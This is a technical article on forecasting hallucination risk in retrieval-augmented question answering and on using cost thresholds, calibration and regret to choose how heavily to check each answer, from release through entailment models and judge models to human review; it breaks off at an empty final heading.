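# Calibrating hallucination risk forecasts for choosing how heavily to check an answer

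## Ungrounded answers, risk forecasts and the choice of check

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, drawing each fragment from a probability distribution learned from a large body of writing. Many organisations use these models to answer questions about their own documents, such as contracts, patient records and product manuals. They usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component finds passages relevant to the question and the model writes an answer from a prompt containing the question and the passages. Sometimes the result is an *ungrounded answer*, meaning one with at least one claim that the passages do not support. This is popularly called hallucination, though authors disagree about what that word covers, and some use it for any factual error.

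Checking answers before users see them catches many of these claims, but it takes time and money, and checking every answer thoroughly can cost more than the errors it prevents. A *risk forecast* is an estimate of the probability that a given answer is, or will be, ungrounded. It lets an operator choose a *guard action* for each answer, from immediate release to human review. The cheapest action depends on where the forecast falls relative to thresholds set by costs.

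### One question through the system

*PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026), a study of when a system should decline to answer, gives the example of an employee who asks a legal assistant, "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" The search component scores the stored passages against the question and returns the best match, a clause that grants statutory redundancy pay after two years of continuous service. The software then puts the clause and the question into one prompt for the model to answer.

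Suppose the model writes that employees qualify after two years of continuous service, that the amount depends on age, weekly pay and length of service, and that claims must reach the employer within thirty days. The retrieved clause supports only the first statement. The model produced the other two because similar sentences tend to follow in texts about redundancy, and the generation step doesn't mark which words came from the passage and which from training. Ungrounded statements most often enter an answer this way. The model can also garble the passage, turning two years into three, or write a fluent answer even though the search returned an irrelevant clause.

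Better search does not reliably fix this. Baidya's pipeline with improved retrieval, reranking and a self-checking step had a hallucination rate of 51.7%, compared with 42.7% for the plain version. Baidya attributes the increase to better retrieval turning up more plausible-looking evidence, which encourages the system to answer questions it should have declined or queried. These results come from one set of pipelines, and Baidya defines hallucination risk as the chance of an incorrect answer, so the figures are not rates of ungrounded answers in the sense above.

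The share of ungrounded outputs (the *base rate*) varies widely by task. *RAGScope* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested lightweight detectors on 2,700 outputs from RAGTruth, a public benchmark in which annotators marked unsupported spans. The base rate was 17.8% for question answering, 22.7% for summaries and 64.3% for text written from structured data.

### Grounded and true are different properties

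The second sentence of the invented answer is true, because British statutory redundancy pay does depend on age, weekly pay and length of service, but it is ungrounded because none of these factors appears in the clause. An answer can also be grounded but false. Suppose the document store still holds a superseded handbook that gives the qualifying period as one year, and the model repeats this accurately. A detector that compares answers with passages will pass the answer because the handbook supports it, so the error has to be corrected in the document store.

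Baidya's example is harder to classify. The assistant replies "Yes" and then states the two-year rule, but the employee has worked there for only fourteen months. Baidya counts the reply as faithful to the clause, which is true of the stated rule. But the "Yes" is a claim about this employee that the clause cannot support, and a strict annotator would mark it as unsupported. Whoever writes the labelling guidelines has to settle such cases early, because the labels determine what the forecasts predict.

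Groundedness has a large practical advantage over truth because the evidence needed to judge it is already in the prompt, while judging truth may require outside sources. But harm to the user is more closely related to whether an answer is true than to whether it is grounded. The *miss cost*, the loss when an ungrounded answer reaches the user, is therefore an average over harmless additions, such as the sentence about weekly pay, and damaging ones, such as an invented deadline.

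### Forecasts before generation and scores after it

A forecast can be made before the model writes anything. The simplest kind uses the question and the document store. Director-AI's *Pre-generation hallucination forecasting*, documentation for a software library that guards language-model output, describes a score based on how vague the question is, how many words it shares with the passages the store would return, and how often past questions of similar shape led to hallucinated answers. Baidya uses the retrieved text more fully. One proposed signal multiplies the similarity of the best passage, the share of the question's terms that the passages contain, a term for the question's clarity and a term for agreement among the passages. A very low value for any one of these therefore lowers the whole signal.

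Other forecasts use the model's internal state. Each layer of the model produces vectors of numbers as it processes a prompt, and a small classifier, or probe, can learn to predict errors from them. The same model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so the outcome is random before generation. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, account for this by drawing ten answers per question and training the probe on the share that are incorrect. Earlier work labelled each question using only the model's most likely answer. That label can mislead, because the most likely answer may be right even when most of the probability is spread over different wrong answers.

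Their target is the error rate across sampled answers, which suits a product that samples its answers. For a product that always serves the most likely answer, that rate can be too high or too low. The target also measures errors against a reference answer, so even a perfect probe of this kind would not give the probability that an answer lacks support in retrieved passages.

Once the answer exists, the event to predict changes again, from whether the model will write an unsupported claim to whether this text contains one. The text is fixed, so the only uncertainty left is whether the detector judges it correctly. A detector that reads the answer can also locate the unsupported words, which no forecast from the prompt can do. Miftakhova and Zaytsev found that its advantage tends to grow as answers need to be longer and involve more reasoning.

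The timing of the forecast also determines which actions are available. Before generation, the system can fetch more passages, pass the question to a stronger model, ask the user for a missing fact, decline to answer, or reserve a place in a reviewer's queue, without first generating an answer it may discard. After generation, it can release the answer, withhold it, attach a warning or request a closer check. It can also retrieve more passages, but then it has to generate a second answer.

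A single probability is not enough to choose among the earlier options. Baidya makes this objection to systems that simply decline above some level of risk. Two questions might both carry a risk of 70%, but the system should decline if the store has nothing on redundancy and ask if only the employee's length of service is missing. The objection is sound for actions that change the answer, but weaker when the decision is only how heavily to check an answer already written.

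Some systems work at both stages. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Semantic Router*, describe HaluGate, part of an open-source program that directs requests to different models. A lightweight classifier first decides whether a query needs fact-checking, and 40–60% of queries skip the later stages. For the rest, a detector marks unsupported spans in the finished answer. The classifier predicts whether a query calls for facts, not the risk of hallucination, so it sends even trivially easy factual questions to the detector and lets creative writing skip it, even when that writing contains an invented fact.

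### The guard actions, from cheapest to dearest

Director-AI's *Hallucination economics* gives a default menu of five actions, each with a cost and a *catch rate*, which is the probability that the action stops an ungrounded answer.

| Guard action | What it involves | Cost (abstract units) | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The answer goes straight to the user | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Simple heuristic, such as word overlap | Count the answer's words that are missing from the passages | 0.01 | 0.55 |
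| Entailment model | A small classifier compares claims with passages | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Escalation, typically to a stronger model as judge | A large model assesses the answer against the passages | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Human review | A person compares the answer with the documents | 5.00 | 0.99 |

These are configurable defaults and should not pass for measurements. An operator has to replace both columns with figures from the deployment.

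The plainest word-overlap check in the RAGScope tests drops common words such as "the" and computes the fraction of the answer's remaining words that do not occur in the context:

risk score = 1 − (answer words also found in the context ÷ answer words)

The sentence "Employees are entitled to redundancy pay after three years of continuous service" contradicts the clause, which sets a two-year rule. If numbers count as content words, seven of the sentence's eight content words occur in the clause, so the score is 1/8, or 0.125. That is low for a sentence that gets the one important fact wrong. An accurate paraphrase in different words would score much worse.

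An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, addresses meaning more directly. It takes a passage and a claim and labels whether the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. HaluGate runs one on each span its detector flags. The model should label "three years" as a contradiction and "within thirty days" as neither, and this distinction helps whoever repairs the answer.

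On an ordinary processor, Liu and colleagues timed the plain overlap score at 0.67 milliseconds per answer, a richer combination of word-based features at 6.22, and two local verifier models at 145.75 and 223.07. The faster verifier thus took about 23 times as long as the richer word-based score, close to the factor of 20 in Director-AI's menu. The extra time did not improve detection in that test, where both verifiers ranked answers less well than plain overlap did.

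A judge model uses a much larger model to read the passages, which adds the cost of another generation. Human review is the most expensive check and is slow, and reviewers can handle only a limited number of answers a day. Director-AI's *Conformal & Uncertainty-Aware Routing* reserves human review for cases where the risk estimate is most uncertain. Its router takes an interval for the probability that the finished answer contains a hallucination. It releases the answer if the top of the interval is low enough and rejects it if the bottom is high enough. Otherwise, it sends the answer to a judge model if the interval is narrow and to a person if it is wide.

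The catch rate also depends on what happens after the detector reports a hallucination. HaluGate can block the answer, put a warning above it, attach a machine-readable flag for other software, or only log the result. Blocking stops every such answer, a warning stops one only if the user heeds it, and logging stops none.

### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

Forecasts can be good in two separate ways. *Discrimination* is how well they rank ungrounded answers above grounded ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ungrounded answer has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen grounded one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Calibration* is how closely forecasts match observed frequencies. If forecasts are perfectly calibrated, 10% of the answers with a forecast of 10% are ungrounded.

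Consider ten answers, two of them ungrounded.

| Forecast risk | Number of answers | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 | 0 |
| 40% | 4 | 0 |
| 60% | 2 | 2 |

There are sixteen ways to pair an ungrounded answer with a grounded one, and in all sixteen the ungrounded answer has the higher forecast. AUROC is 1. Yet the forecasts average 40% when 20% of the answers are ungrounded, and no group's frequency matches its forecast. (Ten answers are far too few to establish miscalibration in practice. Four answers with a true risk of 30% all turn out grounded about a quarter of the time. Suppose the same pattern holds over ten thousand.)

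If an answer is worth checking whenever its risk exceeds 25%, these forecasts lead the system to check all ten answers, eight of them unnecessarily. Dividing every forecast by ten keeps the ranking perfect, but the system then checks none of the answers, and both ungrounded ones reach users. Calibration alone doesn't prevent this either. A forecast of 20% for every answer exactly matches the overall frequency, but it has an AUROC of 0.5 and also lets both ungrounded answers through.

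Whether this matters depends on how the system routes answers. A team that reviews the riskiest 10% of answers, whatever their scores, needs only the ranking. Liu and colleagues evaluate RAGScope this way. They train their scoring model with balanced class weights, which give ungrounded and grounded answers equal total weight in training, whatever their true proportions. This is harmless when only the ranking is used, but hazardous when a system treats the scores as probabilities. In their pooled data, 34.9% of answers are ungrounded, so if the model fits well, an output of 50% corresponds to a real risk of about 35%.

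An example in Director-AI's documentation loads the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." into the store, asks for the capital of France, and reports a risk of 0.36. That score may be adequate for ranking prompts, but the library's cost calculation treats it as a probability, and a probability of 0.36 would mean that more than a third of such answers are ungrounded.

### Weather forecasts and rejected characters

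The rule of acting when a probability exceeds a ratio of costs is much older than language models. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, traces the *cost-loss model* back to Ångström in 1922. In this model, protecting against bad weather costs C whatever happens, while going unprotected costs L if the bad weather comes and nothing otherwise. If the probability of bad weather is p, going unprotected costs pL on average, so protection is cheaper when p exceeds C/L.

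The ratio depends on the user, not the forecast. The meteorologist Allan Murphy, who did much to develop the model, put it at 0.02 to 0.05 for orchardists in 1977, and Richardson cites 0.125 for gritting winter roads. If the chance of damaging weather is 10%, the orchardist should protect the crop, but the road authority should not grit the roads.

The same rule appears in pattern recognition. A machine that reads printed characters can accept its best guess or reject the character and leave it to a person. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rejection rule and the relation between its error rate and rejection rate. The machine rejects a character when the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds a threshold t. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the version based on costs. If correct readings cost nothing,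 the best t is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error, which is equivalent to C/L.

Checking a model's answers differs from both settings because every catch rate is below 1, so checks miss some ungrounded answers, and because there are several levels of checking to choose from. The *switching threshold* between one action and the next is the risk at which the two have equal expected cost. Both classical results also assume correct probabilities. Chow's rule takes the class probabilities as known, and Richardson attaches the C/L threshold to forecasts that are "reliable", the meteorologists' word for calibrated. If 30% of the answers with a forecast of 10% turn out to be ungrounded, a threshold of 20% assigns all of them the lighter action, although the heavier one has the lower expected cost. Richardson's remedy is to relabel the forecasts before comparing them with a threshold,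 so that 10% becomes 30%.

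## Turning costs into risk thresholds

Director-AI's documentation extends the C/L rule to imperfect checks by giving each guard action an expected cost:

expected cost = action cost + risk × (1 − catch rate) × H

Here H is the miss cost, in the same units as the action cost. The operator incurs the action cost on every answer. The second term is the average loss from misses, which happen when an answer is ungrounded and the check lets it through. The best action has the lowest total.

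The documentation works through a question about a patient's last potassium reading, with an H of 100. The output implies a risk of 0.9. Escalating to a judge model therefore has an expected cost of 1 + 0.9 × 0.03 × 100 = 3.7, compared with 5.9 for human review and 9.2 for the entailment model. Releasing the answer unchecked would cost 90 on average, so using the judge model saves 86.3.

### Where two actions cost the same

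Take two actions i and j, where j costs more and catches more. They are equally good at the risk r that satisfies

cost_i + r × (1 − catch_i) × H = cost_j + r × (1 − catch_j) × H

Collecting the terms in r gives the switching threshold:

r = (cost_j − cost_i) / ((catch_j − catch_i) × H)

The numerator is the extra cost of the heavier action. The denominator is the extra loss it would prevent if the answer were certain to be ungrounded. If action i is releasing the answer at no cost and action j is a perfect check, the formula reduces to C/L.

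*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) derives the same comparison for pipelines in which one model's output feeds the next. Its version multiplies the benefit of checking by 1 − g, where g is the chance that the next step introduces its own error. Checking the input can't prevent that error, so a g of 0.2 makes every threshold 1.25 times as high.

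On a graph of expected cost against risk, each action is a straight line that starts at the action's own cost and rises with a slope of (1 − catch rate) × H. Release starts at zero and rises steeply, while human review starts at 5 and is nearly flat. The best action at any risk is the one with the lowest line, and the switching thresholds are the points where a different line becomes the lowest. As risk rises, each new lowest line is flatter than the previous one, so the best check gets heavier.

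Director-AI's default menu gives these thresholds:

| Switch | Risk × H at the switch | H = 10 | H = 100 | H = 1,000 | H = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to word overlap | 0.018 | 0.0018 | 0.00018 | 0.000018 | 0.0000018 |
| Word overlap to entailment | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 | 0.00054 | 0.000054 |
| Entailment to judge model | 11.4 | never | 0.114 | 0.0114 | 0.00114 |
| Judge model to human review | 200 | never | never | 0.20 | 0.02 |

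Human review has the lowest expected cost only when risk × H exceeds 200, so at H = 100 another action costs less even if the answer is certain to be ungrounded. All these figures use a software project's illustrative defaults. According to the project's benchmark, the selector chose the lowest-cost action in every bundled scenario, which confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that the catch rates are accurate.

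A tenfold rise in H divides every threshold by ten. At H = 10,000, the choice between releasing an answer and checking it with a judge model arises only at risks below about 0.1%, so the forecaster has to distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand. At H = 100, the 17.8% base rate for question answering in RAGTruth is already above the threshold for using a judge model, so a forecast saves money only if it identifies answers much safer than average.

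An available action may never be worth using. Each default action is worth using at some level of risk because each further unit of catch rate costs more than the last. If the entailment model caught only 60% of ungrounded answers, its line would lie above the lower edge at every risk, and the system should switch directly from word overlap to the judge at a risk of 0.024. With the other defaults unchanged, the entailment model needs a catch rate above about 63% to be worth using.

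### What a unit is worth

When costs are in abstract units, it is easy to choose a meaningless H. Director-AI's price comparison lists GPT-4o as a judge at $1.16 per thousand calls. If the menu's escalation is one of these calls and costs one unit, a unit is about a tenth of a cent and an H of 100 is less than 12 cents. Human review at five units would cost about half a cent, which pays for less than a second of work by a reviewer earning $30 an hour.

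Suppose instead that a human review takes two minutes, which costs $1, and that a miss costs $100. With the default catch rates, the judge replaces the entailment model at a risk of about 0.00017, even if the entailment model is free, and human review replaces the judge at about 0.5. Nearly every answer then goes to the judge, and the forecast is mostly used to choose which ones a person reads.

Judges vary widely in price, though. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of machine-written misinformation, estimates that an agent that searches the web costs over 20 cents to check an article that some models write for about 0.1 cents. Searches account for roughly two-thirds of the checking cost on average. At 20 cents per check, the risk threshold for switching from a free entailment model to the judge rises to 0.029. Checking also adds delay. Director-AI lists about 2 seconds for the GPT-4o judge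 and 14.2 seconds for its combined mode with Claude Sonnet.

### When the catch rate is wrong

With the default menu and H = 100, the threshold for moving to the judge falls from 0.114 to 0.047 if the entailment model catches 80% of ungrounded answers instead of 90%. An operator who still uses the default threshold will give the lighter check to every answer with a risk between 0.047 and 0.114, even though the judge has a lower expected cost for all of them.

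The threshold is this sensitive because it depends on the difference between two high catch rates. A ten-point error more than doubles the judge's advantage, from 0.07 to 0.17. The same error in the word-overlap check's catch rate, from 0.55 to 0.45, moves that check's lower threshold only from 0.00018 to 0.00022.

The default catch rate of 0.90 is open to some doubt. Director-AI reports 75.6% balanced accuracy for its entailment model on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of about 29,000 samples. Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the share of supported claims that the model passes. A model with that score that catches 90% of unsupported claims must also flag about 39% of supported ones. The expected-cost rule does not yet account for these false alarms.

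### Adding the cost of false alarms

Let B be the cost of blocking a good answer. Each action's expected cost then gains a term:

(1 − risk) × false-alarm rate × B

Solving for the switching threshold as before gives

r = (extra cost + extra false-alarm rate × B) / (extra catch rate × H + extra false-alarm rate × B)

where "extra" means the heavier action's figure minus the lighter one's. The extra false-alarm rate can be negative, since a heavier check may flag fewer good answers.

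If an answer can only be released or withheld, the threshold is B/(B + H). *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies this rule to security alerts, with a cost of 10 for a missed attack and 1 for a false alarm, and escalates an alert when the probability of an attack is above 1/11, or 0.0909. In *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication*, Khadka and Das (2026) express the rule as odds for bank logins, accepting the user while risk/(1 − risk) is below the cost of a false rejection divided by the cost of a false acceptance.

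If the false-alarm rates are 0.15 for word overlap, 0.10 for entailment, 0.05 for the judge and 0.01 for a person, with B = 5 and H = 100, word overlap drops out of the menu. It costs almost nothing to run, but its wrongful blocks now cost 0.75 per good answer. The system releases answers without a check up to a risk of 0.0077, uses entailment up to 0.081, and sends the rest to the judge. The upper threshold has fallen because the judge blocks fewer good answers than entailment does, and the range for release is more than forty times as wide as before.

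With a 39% false-alarm rate for entailment, the best policy no longer uses that check either. It releases answers below a risk of 0.013 and sends everything else to the judge. Leaving false-alarm rates out of the menu can therefore lead to choosing checks that do more harm than good.

B isn't always the smaller cost. *Project Hermes* (2026), which describes a system for checking health predictions from wearable devices, sets the cost of a false migraine alert at 5 after user interviews. It treats a false alert as worse than a missed migraine because false alerts cause anxiety, lead to unnecessary medication and reduce trust. If a person has to handle every flag, correct flags take reviewer time too, so the operator should also count the cost of a review multiplied by the overall share of answers flagged.

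For systems that rewrite a flagged answer instead of blocking it, B is the loss from making a good answer worse. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) records 44 cases in which correction did harm. A second judge model would not have flagged 45.5% of them, so a better check would have prevented only some of the harm.

### Catch rates that vary with the answer

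A check's catch rate depends partly on the kinds of errors present, though the formula treats it as a property of the check alone. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for invented references. GPT-5.1 caught every citation to a nonexistent venue but was weak on real papers with swapped authors or slightly altered titles, so its overall catch rate would change with the mix of errors.

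The catch rate also depends on which model wrote the answer. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had language models judge solutions to problems with known answers. In mathematics, one verifier rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The stronger model's mistakes were more coherent and contained fewer surface slips. These were reasoning errors rather than unsupported claims, so the figures may not carry over to answering questions from documents. Even so, an operator who upgrades the generator should measure the catch rates again.

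Zhou and colleagues found no clear drop in catch rates on harder problems. Harder problems did make verifiers reject more correct solutions, often because the verifier worked out its own answer and got it wrong. On this evidence, difficulty belongs mainly in the false-alarm term.

If catch rates fall where forecast risk is high, the straight cost lines become curves and the thresholds can change a great deal. Suppose that above a risk of 0.20 the entailment model catches 0.70 and the judge 0.75, while a person still catches 0.99. Leaving false alarms aside, at H = 100 and a risk of 0.20 the entailment model costs 6.2, the judge 6.0 and human review 5.2. Human review now has the lowest cost for every answer above that risk, whereas under the default menu it was not justified at any risk. Operators should therefore measure catch rates separately in a few bands of forecast risk.

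Catch rates can also drop for reasons unrelated to the answer. Anand and Singh model a light check that relies on a tool which sometimes degrades without anyone seeing it directly. If the tool is degraded with probability b, and the catch rate then falls to a fraction δ of normal, the expected catch rate is the normal rate times 1 − (1 − δ)b. For the entailment model, a 20% chance that its catch rate has halved reduces the expected rate from 0.90 to 0.81 and lowers the threshold for the judge to 0.05. They tested this policy on simulated data, with costs set by hand.

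*BudgetVerify* (Jenq and Shen, 2026) trains a router to choose between no verification, a light check and a heavy check on financial questions, instead of relying on a single catch rate. The light check looks for local slips such as a miscopied value, while the heavy one solves the problem afresh. To train the router, Jenq and Shen ran all three options on every training example and recorded which gave a correct answer and how many tokens each used. Neither check could fix some of the errors, so spending more tokens on those answers gained nothing, however high their risk. The router achieved better combinations of accuracy and token use than the fixed policies on all six models tested. However, it needs labelled outcomes for every option, and Jenq and Shen trained a separate router for each trade-off between accuracy and token use. By contrast, a system with a risk forecast and measured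 catch rates needs only a new threshold when prices change.

### Checks run one after another

The default menu lists the cost of each action when run alone. If the judge always runs after the entailment model, checking an answer costs 1.20, not 1.00. Suppose the system blocks an answer when either check flags it. The combined catch rate is 0.97 if the judge already catches everything the entailment model does, and 0.997 if the two miss independently. Ignoring false alarms, the risk threshold for adding the judge is 0.143 in the first case and 0.103 in the second.

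It's usually cheaper to see the first check's result before paying for a second. Suppose an answer has a 10% risk and an entailment model with a 10% false-alarm rate finds nothing wrong. Bayes' rule then lowers the risk to 1.2%. A judge whose misses are independent of the model's would still reduce the expected loss by 1.18, more than its price of 1.00. But if the judge raises the combined catch rate only to 0.97, it finds 70% of the remaining errors and saves 0.85, less than its price. A further check is worth buying only if the expected fall in loss exceeds its price, a comparison Khadka and Das call the *value of information*.

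Assuming that two checks make independent errors is a poor default. In the cardiology study, the second judge disputed 3.7% of a sample of supported claims, but it failed to clear 113 of the 235 claims (48%) that the first verifier had wrongly flagged. Someone who multiplied the separate false-alarm rates would have expected the second check to remove almost all the mistaken flags, but it removed about half.

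The average cost of checking an answer depends on how many answers reach each stage. For HaluGate, Liu and colleagues add the cost of the opening classifier to the cost of the later stages multiplied by the share of queries that are factual. If half the queries are factual, the average cost of the later stages falls by roughly half. Kim and colleagues forward only the references that their first tool can't decide, which were 237 of 1,119 in one test. At the default menu's prices, a cascade that forwarded the same share would average about 0.41 per answer instead of 1.20. Kim and colleagues developed the first tool alongside the benchmark, so it may leave more cases undecided elsewhere.

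### Estimating catch rates and H

OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails* starts from a labelled evaluation set, and measuring catch rates requires one too. The operator should run every action on the same labelled answers, including those that the cheap check passed. In the cardiology study, for example, the second judge confirmed 234 of 284 real hallucinations (82.4%), but the first verifier had already flagged all of them, so the figure doesn't cover hallucinations that the first verifier missed.

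An evaluation needs a rule for undecided results before counting them, and that rule should match what the deployed system does with them. Kim and colleagues' own tool catches 82% of bad references if undecided ones pass and 98.7% if they are flagged, but flagging them also raises its false-alarm rate from 5.1% to 14.0%.

Measuring catch rates precisely takes large samples. If the entailment model catches 180 of 200 ungrounded answers, a 95% interval for its catch rate runs from about 0.86 to 0.94. With the judge's catch rate fixed at 0.97 and H at 100, the risk threshold between the two checks could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.27. Finding 200 ungrounded answers means labelling about 1,100 answers if 17.8% are ungrounded, or 10,000 if 2% are. *Removable Defects* (2026), a theoretical paper on when systems should escalate a task, argues that the number of labelled examples needed to certify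 a near-zero miss rate grows in proportion to the loss at stake.

H is harder to measure than B because serious losses are rare. Foley & Lardner's *AI Hallucinations are Creating Real-World Risks for Businesses* lists refunds, penalties and bad decisions among the possible losses, and cites a New York City chatbot that advised people to do illegal things. An operator can estimate H by multiplying the average size of each kind of loss by how often an ungrounded answer causes it, then adding the results. If one in fifty ungrounded answers causes a loss of $5,000 and the others do no harm, H is $100. Khadka and Das suggest A/B tests for the cost of extra login checks, and the same method can help estimate B by showing how many users give up when the system withholds an answer.

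A rough H is often good enough. Without the false-alarm term, only the product of risk and H matters, so overestimating H by a factor of two has the same effect as doubling every forecast. Suppose H is between 50 and 200. An answer with a 3% risk then has an expected loss of 1.5 to 6, and the default menu assigns it the entailment model throughout that range. At a 10% risk, the expected loss is 5 to 20. That range includes the switch at 11.4, so a better estimate of H would be worth having.

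### When H differs by request

Because requests to the same product have different stakes, the system multiplies each answer's risk by that request's H and compares the result with fixed cut-offs, which are 0.018, 0.54, 11.4 and 200 for the default menu. When false alarms are included, the risk thresholds no longer scale exactly with 1/H, so the system has to compare the full expected costs.

Averaging H across requests wastes money. Suppose every answer has a 5% risk, and H is 10 for half the requests and 1,000 for the other half. The low-stakes requests should get word overlap and the high-stakes ones a judge, but using the average H of 505 would send both to the judge. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models a market where every user gets the same service, although a hallucination costs some users 1.5 and others 10. Verification effort, and with it the price,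 rises with the share of high-stakes users, so low-stakes users pay for checking they would not buy for themselves.

If the system can't tell the stakes of a particular request, it should use the average loss among ungrounded answers to similar requests. This is the right figure for an operator who cares only about average loss. An operator who could not survive a single very large loss needs a stricter measure, and Khadka and Das add a penalty for the average loss in the worst few percent of cases.

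The expected-cost rule may also send reviewers more answers than they can read in a day. The remedy is to raise the cost of a review in the formula until they can keep up. At H = 1,000, raising it from 5 to 8 moves the threshold for human review from 0.20 to 0.35, which reserves reviewers for the answers where they prevent the largest losses.

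## Working out what a wrong forecast costs

A wrong forecast adds cost only if it changes the guard action, so a large error can cost nothing and a small one can cost more than a check. *Regret* is the expected cost of the chosen action minus that of the best action, both calculated at the true risk. Since a finished answer is either grounded or not, its "true risk" means the share of ungrounded answers among those the system can't tell apart from it.

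### The regret formula

Suppose the forecast selects a light action i when a heavier action j would have a lower expected cost. At a true risk of r, the regret is

cost_i + r × (1 − catch_i) × H − cost_j − r × (1 − catch_j) × H

which simplifies to (catch_j − catch_i) × H × r − (cost_j − cost_i). At the switching threshold t the two actions have equal expected cost, so cost_j − cost_i equals (catch_j − catch_i) × H × t. Substituting this gives

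regret = (catch_j − catch_i) × H × |r − t|

The absolute value covers the opposite mistake, where the forecast leads to the heavy action when the light one would have been enough. If the forecast and the true risk fall in the same action's range, regret is zero. If several thresholds lie between them, regret is the sum of this expression over those thresholds.

With the default menu at H = 100, the thresholds are 0.00018, 0.0054 and 0.114, and human review is never the cheapest action. Four forecasts then have these costs:

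| Forecast | True risk | Action taken | Best action | Regret | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.43 | Judge model | Judge model | 0 | 0.058 |
| 0.005 | 0.02 | Word overlap | Entailment | 0.51 | 0.0002 |
| 0.43 | 0.02 | Judge model | Entailment | 0.66 | 0.168 |
| 0.004 | 0.20 | Word overlap | Judge model | 7.41 | 0.038 |

In the last row, word overlap has an expected cost of 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.45 × 100 = 9.01, compared with 1.60 for the judge. The forecast is on the wrong side of two thresholds. The threshold between overlap and entailment accounts for 6.81 of the regret, and the threshold between entailment and the judge accounts for the other 0.60.

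The size of a forecast's error is a poor guide to the regret it causes. The first forecast is 24 percentage points too high and causes no regret, while the second is only 1.5 points too low but causes more regret than the expected cost of the right action, which is 0.40.

A different menu can reverse the order. In the earlier dollar example, where a miss costs $100, the judge is the best choice at any risk from about 0.02% to 50%. The last three forecasts all lead to the right choice, the judge, and so have no regret. The first now leads to sending the answer to a person instead, with a regret of about 14 cents.

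A forecast with no regret can still mislead whoever plans the budget. In the table's first row, the system predicts an average cost of 3.01 per answer but incurs 2.29. Director-AI's selector also reports how much loss the chosen action avoids compared with releasing the answer. It would report 64.0 for these answers, but the true figure is 40.7.

### Why low forecasts can cost far more than high ones

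When a forecast is too high and crosses a threshold t, the true risk r is between 0 and t, so the gap |r − t| is at most t. When it is too low and crosses t, r is between t and 1, so the gap can be as large as 1 − t. The worst underestimate therefore causes about 183 times as much loss as the worst overestimate at a threshold of 0.0054, and about 8 times as much at 0.114.

Adding up all the thresholds also shows that underestimates can cost far more than overestimates. At H = 100 the heaviest check in use costs 1, so an overestimate never costs more than 1.00, even if the answer is certain to be grounded. Releasing an answer that is certain to be ungrounded costs 100 when the judge would have cost 4, so the regret is 96. False alarms raise the maximum cost of an overestimate, but only from 1.00 to 1.25 in the earlier example with B = 5.

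This asymmetry depends on the thresholds being close to zero. When the choice is between releasing and withholding an answer, and wrongly withholding one does more harm than releasing a bad one, as in Project Hermes's migraine alerts, the risk threshold for withholding is above 50%. Forecasts that are too high can then do more harm than forecasts that are too low.

A single underestimate can cause a larger loss than a single overestimate, but overestimates may be much more common. Suppose 90% of answers have a true risk of 2% and a forecast of 43%, while 5% have a true risk of 20% and a forecast of 0.4%. Averaged over all traffic, the overestimates cause a loss of 0.59 per answer and the underestimates 0.37. An operator who looked only at the worst individual mistakes would fix the underestimates first, even though they add less to the total loss.

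### The menu as a scoring rule

The same costs can be used to score forecasts once the outcomes are known. Each forecast q receives the cost of the action it led to:

score(q, y) = cost_a(q) + y × (1 − catch_a(q)) × H

Here a(q) is the action chosen from the menu when the forecast is q, and y is 1 if the answer was ungrounded and 0 otherwise. If the true risk is r, the average score for forecast q is the expected cost of a(q) at r. No action has a lower expected cost at r than a(r), so no forecast has a better average score than r. This makes the score a *proper scoring rule*, meaning a forecaster can't gain by reporting anything other than the true probability. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) uses this construction to turn fairly arbitrary statistical decision problems into proper scoring rules.

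For an answer with a true risk of 2%, an honest forecast has an average score of 0.40, where lower is better. Forecasting 0.5% gives 0.91 and forecasting 43% gives 1.06. Forecasting 5% also gives 0.40, because it leads to the same action as forecasting 2%. In general, a wrong forecast never improves the menu's average score, and it has no effect on the score if the action stays the same.

*Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) proves that, for events that either happen or don't, the regret from acting on forecasts equals the regret under a matching proper score, which is unique apart from a term the forecast can't affect. An operator can therefore reason about either the decisions or the score. Because the matching score depends on the menu, two operators with different menus may rank the same two forecasters differently and both be right.

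General-purpose scores also imply a particular set of decisions. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) describes Schervish's 1989 result that any proper scoring rule is equivalent to the expected payoff from a collection of yes-or-no decisions with different thresholds. The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, spreads those thresholds evenly from 0 to 1, so about 89% of its weight is above 0.114, the default menu's highest threshold at H = 100. The menu's weights, which are the catch differences multiplied by H, are 55 at 0.00018, 35 at 0.0054 and 7 at 0.114.

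That explains the last column of the table. A forecast's expected Brier score exceeds that of the true risk by the square of the forecast's error, which is larger for the first forecast, which has no regret, than for the last, which has the most. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and it penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily than the Brier score does. It correctly rates the last forecast as the worst of the four, but it still penalises the first about nine times as heavily as the second, even though the second has regret and the first has none.

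### Systematic overconfidence

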